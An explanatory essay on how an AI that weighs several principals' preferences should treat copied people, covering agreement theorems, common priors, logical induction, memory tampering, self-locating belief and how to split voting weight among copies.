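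People can agree quickly and still change their answer later, as Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) show in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*. In one of their games, Alice and Bob each receive a number from a long list and have to decide whether their numbers are equal or next to each other. The odds are set so that a player with a number from the middle of the list thinks "different" is more likely, while a player with a number at either end thinks "equal" is. If both players keep announcing their best guess, they usually both say "different", and each round only rules out the two ends of the remaining list. With a list of 1,000 numbers and both players holding 500, this goes on for about 500 rounds before they discover that the numbers are equal. They would have known at once if each had said whether their number was odd or even.

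In another of their games, each player has a random number from 0 to 99, and both must name the last two digits of the sum. A correct answer of 0 scores very slightly more than any other correct answer, so both players favour 0 immediately, and nothing they say about their favourite answer will change that. They are right one time in a hundred. But Bedaywi and colleagues prove a lower limit on the expected score when players reach an agreement that further talk would not change. If scores are never negative and two bits of conversation are enough to achieve some expected score, these players get at least half of it.

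Ana's AI should ask the copies what they have seen, and ask for their opinions only when they can't put the evidence into words. If their opinions are equal, the weights stay constant, but the AI could still spend the malaria money badly.

### Where a prior comes from

All of this relies on the common prior. Two people who share all their evidence might attribute any remaining disagreement to different priors. Hanson (2006) argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that they can do this consistently only if they also disagree about where those priors came from.

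He asks each person to imagine a point before she had her prior, when she did not yet know who would get which prior. He calls her beliefs at that point her pre-prior. Her actual prior should equal her pre-prior updated on who received which prior. So if she thinks an event would be just as likely had she and someone else swapped priors, their two priors must give that event the same probability.

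Most people would find this condition hard to satisfy. Suppose you are more optimistic than your sister because you inherited a different gene. The rules of inheritance treat you both alike, and the gene did not come to you because the world was better than she thought, so you have no grounds for remaining more optimistic than she is. Two astronomers who have seen the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite face a similar problem. Each has to believe that the way the universe is pushed her own prior in the right direction, but not the other's.

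Copies have nothing to dispute about the origins of their priors, since both came from Ana's genes and her life before she was copied. They have learned different things since then, but Hanson says we should model such differences as differences in information, not in priors. Two copies can therefore have different "priors" in Critch and Russell's sense while sharing one in Hanson's.

The argument also covers a faulty copying machine. Suppose the machine tosses a coin to decide which copy becomes slightly more hopeful about vaccines than Ana was, at 60%, and which becomes slightly less hopeful, at 40%. The coin has nothing to do with vaccines and could just as easily have landed the other way, so if the copies learn about the toss, both should return to Ana's 50%.

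One can reject Hanson's condition. Every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, and a person might say she need not give up her starting point merely because an imperfect process gave it to her. This argument is more persuasive for someone with nothing else to fall back on, but the hopeful copy remembers being at 50% and knows exactly what moved her.

### Does this apply to real people?

Critch doesn't think Aumann's theorem describes people. In a 2020 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he objected that people differ in their genes and cultures, and that a person's prior, if she has one, dates from before she met many others. He also doubted that people ever have common knowledge of a disagreement. Two people arguing about privacy from AI systems may reduce their dispute to whether people without privacy will be distressed, then stop without checking whether they mean the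 same thing by "distressed". In his experience, a longer conversation always turns up some confusion or difference in information that neither had noticed.

The objection to assuming common priors doesn't apply to copies at the moment they split. The objection about words is much weaker for them, because both learned "distressed" from the same people in the same situations, though it gradually gets stronger as they live apart. But if longer conversations always uncover a misunderstanding or a difference in information, as Critch's last observation suggests, copies who keep talking should run out of things to disagree about. This assumes that they reason as the theorem requires, which is a separate problem.

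Imperfect common knowledge can also be measured. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) recounts Monderer and Samet's result, later refined by Neeman, that if people with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors for an event, those posteriors differ by at most 1 − p. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, prove similar limits for another approximate notion of common knowledge, and their results extend to people who exchange noisy messages.

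Critch told Filan that real people might score 0.3 on a scale where the theorem requires 1. If p were 0.3, their posteriors could differ by 70 percentage points, so the theorem would hardly restrict them. But the bet on the cake appeals to both copies only if Ana-1 gives red a probability above two-thirds and Ana-2 gives it a probability below one-third. Common p-belief with p at two-thirds rules out a gap that large. Copies who have been apart for a few weeks and trust each other could plausibly reach that level.

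Small gaps between the copies' probabilities can still move the weights, because the weights depend on the ratio of those probabilities, not the difference. If Ana-1 gives some observation a 4% chance and Ana-2 gives it 1%, they are only three percentage points apart, but an AI that makes the observation multiplies the ratio of Ana-1's weight to Ana-2's by four. So when the copies nearly agree, large shifts are unlikely but possible.

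### Evidence the other copy can't check

Aumann notes that two people who tell each other their posteriors gain common knowledge of them only if they trust each other. Ana-2 may have good reason to lie, or she may have evidence that nobody else can verify, such as a pain only she feels.

Lying about the clues would not make both copies willing to bet. Milgrom and Stokey's argument relies on what people are willing to sign, so it holds even if the copies never tell each other anything. Whatever Ana-1 says about her clue, Ana-2 can ask herself why Ana-1 wants this bet.

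Unverifiable evidence does make it important when the copies adopt the policy. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six meanings of efficiency. They depend on when we assess people's welfare, and on whether we take into account that people will report honestly only if it pays. We can assess welfare before anyone learns anything in private, after each person has learned her own part, or once everything is public. For Ana-1, the cake policies look like this:

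| What Ana-1 knows | Always share | Bet on colour |
|---|---|---|
| No clues yet | 20 | 15 |
| Her clue points to red | 20 | 27 |
| Her clue points to green | 20 | 3 |
| Both clues, which conflict | 20 | 15 |

Only the second row favours the bet. Once each person knows her own information, the usual test is whether a policy would be at least as good for everyone, whatever each of them might have learned. The bet fails this test because Ana-1 would have opposed it if her clue had pointed to green. Critch and Russell compare policies using only the beliefs that the principals actually hold when they adopt the policy, so the bet counts as an improvement for both copies.

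Under constant weights, a copy gains nothing by lying about her clue, just as she has no reason to lie about the vaccine trials. But she can gain by lying about illness. Suppose the AI has promised the whole comfort sum to whichever copy falls ill but cannot tell who is ill. The healthy copy gets nothing if she admits she is well. If she claims to be ill too, the AI can only split the money, and she gets 7. She therefore has a reason to lie, which lowers the value of the policy to Ana before the split from 8 back to 7.5.

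The AI could do better by threatening to destroy the money if both copies claim to be ill, since it knows that exactly one is. The healthy copy would then gain nothing by lying, and a token payment for admitting that she is well would make honesty the better choice. (Threatening to spend the money on malaria instead would work poorly, because both copies would be pleased with that outcome.) But if both do claim to be ill, both will want the AI to relent, and the threat works only if the AI would still carry it out.

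Even a policy that accounts for dishonesty in this way may lose a vote. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone rejects a rule that is efficient given people's incentives to lie. They call a rule durable if it would withstand such a vote, and prove that some efficient rules are durable.

*Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) studies how the timing of an agreement interacts with private information. Timing matters a lot for Ana's copies because both want the insurance before either knows who will be ill, but a week later, a copy who feels perfectly well would rather keep her half of the money. If Ana-2 is suddenly keen to sign by then, Ana-1 should suspect that Ana-2 is unwell. The same inference that protects the copies from a bad bet now keeps them from agreeing on a good policy. If somebody copies Ana without warning, her copies should therefore agree on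 insurance as soon as they wake, before either can see a doctor.

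## What could leave copies with a lasting disagreement?

Copies end up agreeing if they update their shared prior correctly and talk for long enough. But they may keep disagreeing if one copy thinks harder than the other, somebody tampers with a copy's mind, or the copies don't know which of them is which. Only some of these disagreements affect the AI's weights, which change only when the copies give different probabilities to what the AI observes.

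### Thinking without new evidence

The theorems so far describe people who change their beliefs only when they observe something. Critch told Filan that real people and computers also change their minds "merely by thinking", and called the framework's omission of this a major shortcoming. If someone thinks longer and decides she should have started from a different prior, Critch would say she has become a different Bayesian agent.

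*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for being unsure what a computer will output. You may not know the input, which might depend on a coin toss you didn't see. Or you may know exactly what the computer does but not have worked out the answer, as when it calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Thinking can resolve only the second kind of doubt. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that kind, because it requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is odd, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is odd, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

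Suppose a factory colours its cakes by successive digits of π, starting far into the expansion, with red for odd digits and green for even ones. Both copies know this. Ana-1 spends the weekend calculating and becomes 99% sure of the colour of each of the next ten cakes. Ana-2 goes to the beach and gives each colour 50%. They then adopt a policy that starts them with equal weights, and Ana-1 is right every time. Her weight rises to 66% after the first cake and 80% after the second. After the tenth, it is more than 900 times Ana-2's.

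One calculated digit works like private evidence that had a 50% chance at the split, so it can at most double the ratio of the weights. But Ana-1's method gives her a new digit for every cake, so the ratio can keep doubling for as long as the AI runs. Because one digit of π doesn't help Ana-2 guess the next, the ratio doesn't level off as it did when the copies had opened different boxes.

Talking before they sign would resolve most of their disagreement, because Ana-1 can show her working. If checking all of it takes too long, Ana-2 can check a few digits and trust the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verified some of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results and came to trust others that he could not yet prove.

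Their paper also describes an ideal way to form beliefs about mathematics by thinking. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. A reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited sum. Such a reasoner assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7, until it can work out the answer. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. If Ana-1 reasons just as Ana-2 would but has had longer to think, Ana-1 already holds the opinion that Ana-2 would reach later, so Ana-2 has good reason to adopt it now.

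Further thought would also bring the copies' beliefs together. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probability for any claim eventually settles, and that it settles at 1 for anything provable. If a probability kept swinging between 40% and 60%, a trader could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying at the low price and selling at the high one. These results concern the very long run, though, and the algorithm that achieves them is far too slow to use. Further thought after signing also wouldn't help Ana-2, because the AI's formula uses the beliefs she had when she signed. It would be simpler for the copies to have the AI calculate the digits and tell them both before they sign.

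Some mathematical claims have neither a proof nor a disproof. A logical inductor's probability for such a claim settles strictly between 0 and 1, and copies whose ways of thinking have diverged might settle on different numbers and never agree. This should hardly affect the weights. Suppose the AI is watching a program that never stops, although no proof can show this. The copies may disagree forever about whether it will ever stop. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor learns not to expect such a program to stop within any length of time it can calculate, so both copies come to predict that the AI will see the program still running. A mathematical disagreement can move the weights a lot only if a few days of calculation would have settled it.

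### When somebody alters one copy

A copy can deserve less weight merely because someone might have tampered with her memory. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. A man has experience A if a coin lands heads and experience B if it lands tails. If he has B, his memory of it will later be replaced with a false memory of A. While he is having A, he knows that the coin landed heads. Later he can be only 50% sure, even though his memory is accurate, because he would remember A either way.

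Suppose both copies saw A, but only Ana-2's memory was at risk, and they sign without discussing what they saw. Ana-1 gives a record of heads a probability of 100%, and Ana-2 gives it 50%. If the AI then finds that record, Ana-1's weight rises from 50% to 67%, even though Ana-2 has reasoned correctly throughout. One conversation with Ana-1 would have restored Ana-2's certainty.

A false memory is worse for her if she doesn't suspect it. If somebody gives her a vivid memory of watching the cake factory throw out all its red colouring, and she becomes certain that every cake will be green, the first red cake permanently reduces her weight to zero, which genuine evidence could not have done.

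Changing how Ana-2 learns can do almost as much damage. When each copy had opened ten boxes, Ana-1 had only about 9 times Ana-2's weight after the AI had seen 60 red cakes and 40 green ones. Suppose somebody edits Ana-2's mind before she signs, so that she keeps giving red a 25% chance whatever she sees. Her first prediction stays the same, but after those 100 cakes Ana-1 has about 130 billion times her weight. The shared prior limited how much difference private evidence could make, but Ana-2 no longer updates that prior.

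One copy can also persuade the other without evidence, and may benefit from doing so. Suppose half a cake is worth 20 to each copy and a whole cake is worth 30. Both copies think the next cake is equally likely to be red or green, until Ana-1 convinces Ana-2 that it is 99% likely to be green. With equal starting weights, the AI gives Ana-1 the whole cake if it is red and splits it evenly if it is green. Ana-1 now expects 25, up from 20 for an even split regardless of color. Ana-2 expects 19.8, so she hardly notices a loss, but she would expect only 10 if she still held her earlier beliefs.

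The AI could use Ana-2's altered beliefs or the ones she would have if they had not been altered. The theorem is about the beliefs she has when she signs, since she judges the policy by those. Critch suggests that a machine should probably learn people's priors, because people would find them hard to specify. But a machine that learned Ana-2's beliefs by watching her would learn the altered ones. The AI could instead start from Ana's prior and update it on what Ana-2 really saw, which would bring the ratio in the 100-cake example back to about 9. That requires a record of what she saw, and the altered Ana-2 may think the resulting policy is bad.

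The best test is probably whether Ana-2 would keep the belief after learning how she got it. Hanson's argument about the origins of priors suggests that she should drop a belief a technician gave her at random. Persuasion is harder to judge, because Ana-1 may have given her a good argument and so helped her think. If she knows where a belief came from, has examined the reasons for it and still holds it, the AI should treat it as hers, even though the shared prior no longer limits how much weight she can lose. An alteration after signing doesn't raise this question.

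### Not knowing which copy one is

Two copies who wake in identical rooms may know everything about the experiment except which of them is in the old body. The philosopher Adam Elga argued that someone in this position should give each possibility the same probability. The two main schools of thought about such cases both follow this rule when the number of copies is known, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

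Each copy then thinks there is a 50% chance that she is in the old body. They aren't disagreeing, because "she" refers to a different person each time. *Agreement on anthropics* uses its own author as an example. You and the author needn't give the same probability to "I wrote this essay", but you should agree on the probability that the author wrote it. If the AI sees the copy in the old body ask for tea, its weights on the two Anas don't change, because both gave that request the same probability.

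The two schools disagree about the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she doesn't remember Monday's waking. "Halfers" think that when she wakes she should still give heads a probability of 1/2, because she always knew she would wake. "Thirders" think she should give it 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads.

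Caie, in *Agreement and Updating For Self-Locating Belief*, turns this into a story about copying. Esme falls asleep in a red room. If the coin lands tails, a duplicate of her also wakes, in a blue room. Each person who wakes keeps her eyes shut at first and then looks around. Adam stays awake elsewhere and learns nothing about the coin, but he and Esme can work out each other's beliefs perfectly. Their probabilities for heads are as follows:

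| | Eyes shut | Sees the red room |
|---|---|---|
| Esme, as a halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Esme, as a thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Esme, as a "double-halfer" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Adam | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The halfer gets 2/3 for heads by dividing the 50% for tails equally between Esme and the duplicate. Seeing the red room rules out the duplicate's 25%, and heads has 50 of the remaining 75 percentage points. A double-halfer doesn't change her view of the coin when she learns which person she is. Caie thinks there must be some rational way of updating that lets people who know all about each other's beliefs agree about the world, and concludes that this counts against both the ordinary halfer and the thirder.

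This particular gap cannot divide two copies. Once Esme and her duplicate know about each other, they know that the coin landed tails.

### Can two copies share everything and still differ?

A slightly different experiment can leave the copies disagreeing. Suppose Ana-1 wakes as Beauty does, on Monday after heads and on both Monday and Tuesday after tails, with no memory of an earlier waking. Ana-2 wakes only once, on Monday or Tuesday, depending on a second coin. Neither knows what day it is. They meet, tell each other everything they know, and consider how the first coin landed.

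Ana-1 and Ana-2 can understand each other's reasoning and still disagree about the coin. Ana-2 reasons that after tails she was sure to find Ana-1 awake, while after heads she had only a 50% chance. The probability of heads and a meeting was therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of tails and a meeting was 0.5, so she gives heads 1/3. If Ana-1 is a halfer, she gave heads 1/2 when she woke. Whichever day it was, there was a 50% chance that Ana-2 would be awake too, so meeting her is no evidence about the coin, and Ana-1 stays at 1/2.

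Nick Bostrom calls probabilities like these "observer-relative chances". John Pittard's "When Beauties Disagree" defends a kind of halfing that leads two people in an experiment to disagree in the same way. According to Conitzer, Pittard thinks this disagreement may be reasonable because in some situations what a person should believe depends on her perspective, even after unlimited discussion.

If the copies adopt a policy with equal weights when they meet and the AI then looks at the coin, Ana-1's weight rises to 60% after heads and falls to 43% after tails. So this disagreement affects the AI, unlike the one about who is in the old body. Conitzer makes a similar distinction between Pittard's case and one discussed by the philosopher Caspar Hare, in which two people each think they are the one with "present experiences". Nobody, including the AI, can settle a bet about whose experiences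 are the present ones, whereas a neutral party can settle one about the coin.

Conitzer objects that an outsider could exploit people who disagree as Pittard's do, because the bets can be settled. For example, the outsider could give Ana-2 34 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if the coin landed heads, then sell it to Ana-1 for 49 cents, making 15 cents however the coin landed. Ana-1 makes the bad trade, because only a third of the meetings would follow heads. In 1,200 runs of the experiment, there would be about 300 meetings after heads and 600 after tails.

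*Agreement on anthropics* traces such disagreements to the groups that people compare themselves with. A common halfer rule is to reason as if you were picked at random from everyone of your own kind. In the essay's example, people of two kinds, A and B, start out thinking two worlds equally likely. Every A meets a B in the first world, but only a quarter of them do in the second. Every B meets an A in both worlds. An A who meets a B therefore concludes that the first world is four times as likely as the second, while the B still thinks the odds are even. In an everyday version, a husband in a town with too few women takes his marriage as a sign that the imbalance is smaller than he thought. His wife expected to have a husband who would conclude this however large the imbalance was, so hearing it doesn't change her estimate.

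Copies are less likely to differ in this way than strangers, because they inherited the same idea of what their own kind is. Ana-1 stayed at 1/2 because she considered only her own wakings. If both copies reason as if the present waking were picked at random from all of both copies' wakings, both give heads 3/7. They also agree if Ana-1 follows the thirder's rule, because she then gives heads 1/3, as Ana-2 does. According to *Agreement on anthropics*, people who follow that rule may disagree before they meet but agree afterwards, because the meeting puts them in matching positions.

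Caie's thirder disagrees with Adam while her eyes are shut, which seems to be an exception, but Adam has only predicted her beliefs. If he spoke to her, and would never have spoken to a duplicate, she would know that she was Esme and would change her credence to 1/2. Caie considers a similar defence but rejects it because it implies that people who are unsure who they are sometimes cannot share their evidence.

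Double-halfers agree with Adam throughout, but the most natural version of their view has a serious flaw. Under that version, Beauty rules out the possibilities her evidence excludes and keeps the relative chances of the rest unchanged. Conitzer tests this with two fair coins. Beauty wakes on both days and sees the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, without knowing which day it is. If she sees heads, she can rule out only two tails. Three equally likely combinations remain, and the coins match in only one of them, so she gives a match a probability of 1/3. She does the same if she sees tails. On Sunday she therefore gives a match 1/2 even though she knows she will give it 1/3 after she wakes and sees a coin. Thirders give 1/2 throughout.

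### Deciding without settling the question

Armstrong argues that probability is the wrong tool here. Thirders and halfers are both right about how often heads comes up, because thirders count wakings and halfers count experiments. He proposes that copies should decide what to do without first deciding how likely they are to be one copy or another. They need only the probabilities an outsider would accept, their aims, and the fact that identical copies in identical situations will choose alike. He calls the belief that they will choose alike self-confirming, because the copies make it true by acting on it.

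Suppose a coin flip decides whether a machine makes one copy or two, and each copy can pay 60 cents for a ticket worth €1 if there are two. If every copy buys, a single copy loses 60 cents, while two copies gain 40 cents each, or 80 cents in total. Copies who care about their total wealth should buy, because the plan gains 10 cents on average. Copies who care about their average wealth should refuse, because a gain of 40 cents each doesn't make up for an equally likely loss of 60 cents. The first group bets like thirders and the second like halfers, but they differ in their aims, and neither has had to say how likely it is that there are two copies.

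Ana-1 and Ana-2 could use the same approach before signing at their meeting. From the outside, heads followed by a meeting has a probability of 25%, and tails followed by a meeting has a probability of 50%. If both copies judge the policy by these numbers, P₁ and P₂ are equal and the weights don't change. Ana-1 can remain a halfer, because the weights no longer depend on an argument about self-location. The copies may still want different things.

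Armstrong claims only that agents who follow this theory can secure certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory of decision. It fits well with asking what Ana would have wanted before the experiment, and a thirder can follow it without giving up her beliefs. Cooper and colleagues cite a result by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that, in situations with exact copies, a thirder who considers only what her own choice causes could always accept the best plan made in advance. She may also find other plans acceptable, so the copies might still need to agree explicitly on the best one.

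The AI itself could also be copied. Critch's theorem assumes a sharp boundary between the machine and the world it observes, an assumption he calls highly inappropriate if somebody may copy or simulate the machine. If two copies of the AI wake in different rooms, and one sees a red cake while the other sees a green one, they would follow the formula by moving the weights in opposite directions. Before anyone copies the AI, its principals would have to decide whether its copies should pool what they see or each settle the bets using only its own observations.

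## What happens to the copies' share when someone who was not copied is also a principal?

Suppose Ana shares ownership of the AI with her friend Ben. They have pooled their savings, and the AI gives each of them half the weight. Ana wants this year's donation to go to malaria, and Ben wants it to go to the town library. Each of them scores 10 if all the money goes to their own cause, 7 if half does and 0 if none does. The copies had the same scores for the comfort money, so the AI again splits the sum. It would give all of it to one cause only if that side's weight rose above 0.7.

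Suppose Ana and Ben each have half the weight in an AI's policy, and a machine then copies Ana but not Ben. If they adopted the policy before the copying, Ana's aims keep half the weight, and her own wishes determine how the AI treats her copies. But if Ana-1, Ana-2 and Ben adopt a new policy after the split, they need starting weights for three people. Critch and Russell's theorem takes starting weights as given, so it doesn't determine how the copying should change Ben's share.

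### Dividing Ana's weight or doubling it

If the copies have the same beliefs and aims, they give the same probability P to what the AI observes, and their terms in its formula differ only in the weights:

w₁ × P × E[U] + w₂ × P × E[U] = (w₁ + w₂) × P × E[U].

If each copy gets a quarter, the two quarters add up to Ana's old half. Every action then scores what it did before the copying, so the policy doesn't change. The same would be true of a thousand copies with a two-thousandth each.

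If each copy instead gets as much weight as Ana had, the two copies and the other principal get a third each. The copies' combined weight is then 2/3, up from Ana's 1/2. This is still just below 0.7, so the AI still splits the donation. With k copies, the combined weight is k/(k + 1), so a third copy raises it to 3/4 and the library gets nothing, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

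Researchers who combine probabilities have a similar rule about splitting. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) model an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes. To combine agents, they raise each one's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiply them together, and rescale the results to sum to one. Suppose one agent gives red 80%, another gives it 50%, and each has a weight of 1/2. The combined probability of red is 67%. If two copies of the first agent replace it, each with a weight of 1/4, the answer is still 67%, because 0.8^¼ × 0.8^¼ = 0.8^½. If all three agents had equal weights, it would rise to 72%.

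Lee and colleagues prove that the result stays the same even if the parts differ, as long as their weights add up to the original's weight and combining them gives back the original's probabilities. Critch and Russell's AI averages where this method multiplies, so only the case of identical parts carries over directly.

The rule is clearly right for opinions, since hearing the same opinion from two identical people is no more informative than hearing it once. It is less clearly right for needs, because a second Ana needs her own food and warmth.

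### When the copies expect different things

Now suppose the copies live apart for a year before they adopt the policy with Ben, and don't compare notes. Ana's half of the weight is divided equally between them. The AI then observes something to which the three principals had given different probabilities:

| Principal | Starting weight | Probability given | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
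| Ana-1 | 1/4 | 0.08 | 0.0200 | 47% |
| Ana-2 | 1/4 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 6% |
| Ben | 1/2 | 0.04 | 0.0200 | 47% |

The copies together now have 53% of the weight. The figure is the same if we treat them as a single principal who started with half the weight and gave the observation 0.045, the average of the two copies' probabilities.

If Ana had stayed single, she would have a 67% share with Ana-1's view or a 20% share with Ana-2's. The copies' share is higher than the midpoint of those figures, 43%. It can never be lower than the midpoint, because each further increase in the probability a side gave adds less to its share than the last.

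The AI would still split the donation at 67%, but would give everything to the library at 20%. Malaria gets half the money with two copies, whereas with a single Ana it would have got half or none, depending on which year she had.

Copying can also reduce the money that goes to malaria. If Ana-1 had given the observation a probability of 0.12, a single Ana with her view would have 75% of the weight, and malaria would get everything. The copies would have 62%, and malaria would get half. Being copied would then give Ana a certain 7, while staying single would give her either 10 or 0. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up with either view, staying single is worth 5 to her, so she prefers to be copied.

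### How much the hedge guarantees

Suppose k copies divide Ana's weight w equally. Before rescaling, their combined weight is

w × (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ) / k.

The sum in brackets is at least as large as its largest term, so the copies together keep at least 1/k of the weight that the best forecaster among them would have had if it had started with all of w. The same bound holds for their percentage share, because reducing the weight on Ana's side also reduces the total. In the example, the copies are guaranteed at least half of 67%, and they have 53%.

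The guarantee matters most when the evidence is strong. If the better copy alone would have ended up with 1,000 times Ben's weight, or 99.9% of the total, two copies together end up with at least 500 times his weight, or 99.8%. A single Ana with the worse view might have ended up with almost nothing. But if every copy predicts much worse than Ben, they all lose weight to him, and the guarantee helps little.

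As long as the copies divide Ana's weight, Ben has no reason to fear that she will hedge by sending out copies with opposing forecasts. Suppose one copy is sure of red and the other is sure of green, so that one of them is always right. The average of their forecasts is 50%, which a single Ana could have held. Any average of forecasts is itself a forecast that one person could hold. By Ben's own probabilities, the ratio of the copies' combined weight to his doesn't rise on average, however they vary their opinions.

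The copies could usually do better by sharing their evidence before signing, so the hedge is useful mainly when they can't talk or can't resolve their disagreement.

It is also useful only for aims that the copies share. Suppose Ana-2 has given up on malaria and wants the money for seabirds. Malaria then has 47% of the weight and seabirds have 6%. If there were only one Ana, malaria would have 67% if she held Ana-1's view, and seabirds would have 20% if she held Ana-2's. Each copy's cause therefore has less weight than it would if she were the only Ana, because the copies now compete for the same money.

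Most copies would be somewhere in between. If both still care about malaria but each also wants her own comfort, the hedge protects the money for malaria. But Ana-2's comfort, which started with half the priority of Ben's, now has an eighth.

### Should copies divide one share?

*Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among copied minds, asks what happens to "one person, one vote" when a person can be copied repeatedly. A common answer is to divide the vote. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley proposes counting the original biological person once, so if that person's mind is uploaded and duplicated, all the copies share one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. The rules for sharing them still have to be worked out.

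Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, they would change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". They suggest, as one possible change, requiring a person who creates copies of herself to share her voting power with them.

The main argument for dividing one share among the copies is that it removes the incentive to copy oneself for influence. If every copy got a full share, Ben would have to copy himself to keep up with Ana. Once there were ten of each, each side would again have half the weight, but the same savings would have to support twenty people.

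The argument against splitting one person's share among her copies is that each copy has needs of her own. If a thief copies Ana nine times in her sleep, each of the resulting ten people has a twentieth of the weight, and Ben has ten times as much as any of them, though none of the ten chose this. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss a principle under which two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. If Ana is copied only once, and Ana-2's toothache hurts as much as Ben's, it is hard to justify counting it half as much merely because a machine made her. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person, but there is less reason for that doubt once the copies have lived apart.

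### Should each copy have a full share?

Equal moral status seems to support a full share each, but it gives Ana's cause an advantage as well as her comfort. Let M and L stand for the two causes, malaria and the library, and let C₁, C₂ and C₃ stand for the comfort of Ana-1, Ana-2 and Ben. The AI maximises one of these sums:

- Divided share: ½M + ½L + ¼C₁ + ¼C₂ + ½C₃
- Full share each: ⅔M + ⅓L + ⅓C₁ + ⅓C₂ + ⅓C₃

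If the AI divides one share between the copies, it weighs the two causes equally but gives each copy's comfort half the priority of Ben's. If it gives each copy a full share, it gives everyone's comfort equal priority but weighs malaria twice as heavily as the library.

A compromise that counts each cause once and each person's comfort once isn't Pareto-optimal. Under that rule, the AI spends until one more euro would add the same amount to each of the five scores. If it then moved one euro from each copy's comfort to malaria, each copy would lose one euro's worth of comfort and gain two euros' worth of malaria spending. Both copies would prefer this, and Ben would lose nothing. But he would see that money he had conceded for the copies' comfort was now paying for their cause.

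Some of this inefficiency may be worth accepting. The principals could guarantee each copy a minimum of food and medicine and divide Ana's weight for everything else. Ben would still have to contribute to that minimum for every new copy. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar problem, in which people can have babies every few minutes, and suggest that prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. Ana could likewise set aside money for each copy before making it. That would not help if a thief made the copies, but then it would be fair to ask Ben to contribute.

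Critch leaves the choice of weights to bargaining, but bargaining still requires deciding how to count copies. In John Nash's standard solution, the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains. Suppose they have €90 to divide, each side gains in proportion to what its cause gets, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Ana and Ben would get €45 each. If two copies bargain as separate parties, malaria's gain enters the product twice, and malaria gets €60. Ben can object that the copies should count as one party, and Nash's formula doesn't settle whether he is right.

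The copies might get a larger share just because they have better alternatives to a deal. Two people can earn two salaries and may be able to afford their own AI. Critch warns that a party may exaggerate her alternatives to get a higher starting weight. Ana could do this by threatening to make copies who would not need Ben. Shulman and Bostrom object that weights based on bargaining power come close to "might makes right" and give no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable.

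### Should the share depend on how different the copies are?

The copies' combined share could also increase as they grow apart. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) argues that an agent should value an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, weighting each person's by their "connectedness" to the agent. This is meant to describe what an AI or a person has reason to care about, and Hendrycks extends it to officials acting for a community. Using it to set principals' weights requires some adaptation, because it isn't a proposal for dividing control of an AI among them.

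In the simplest version, an agent's identity is a collection of independent pieces of information, such as memories and skills. Each person gets credit for the pieces they carry, split with anyone else who carries the same ones, so two fresh copies of Ana get half each. Hendrycks compares deleting identical copies of an AI to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, which would leave the play intact.

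To adapt this, suppose that Ana and Ben each consist of 100 equal-sized pieces and have none in common. At the split, the copies share Ana's 100 pieces, so together they get half the weight. Later, both copies have lost the same 20 pieces, and each has gained 20 new ones that the other lacks. There are now 220 distinct pieces, and the copies hold 120 of them, or about 55%. If the copies had nothing in common, they would hold 200 out of 300, or two-thirds. The adapted rule therefore starts by dividing Ana's share between the copies and gradually moves towards giving each a full share as they diverge.

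This has some appeal, because Ana gains nothing by making identical copies, while copies who have become different people eventually count as two. But the result depends on whose identity we measure. If we measure only how much of the original Ana survives, new experiences don't add to a copy's weight, and a copy who loses her memory loses weight to the one who remembers.

The essay *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* argues against dividing concern among similar beings. It says the theory implies that if Bob is being tortured, creating a million more tortured copies of him would not be bad, since they would only divide the concern he already receives. It also objects that similarity is morally irrelevant, because a stranger doesn't matter more for sharing your favourite colour. The point about Bob applies to the adapted rule too. If Ana's copies were still identical and both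 had toothache, the AI would give their combined pain no more weight than the pain of a single Ana.

Copies could also exploit the rule by becoming different in ways that don't matter. Hendrycks suggests a measure that ignores random noise, so they couldn't gain by memorising meaningless numbers. But they could each learn a different language while remaining equally devoted to fighting malaria, and their cause would gain weight against the library. A simpler rule, under which copies get full votes after a waiting period, would stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging afterwards, but it wouldn't stop them from making copies far enough in advance who were likely to keep voting the same way.

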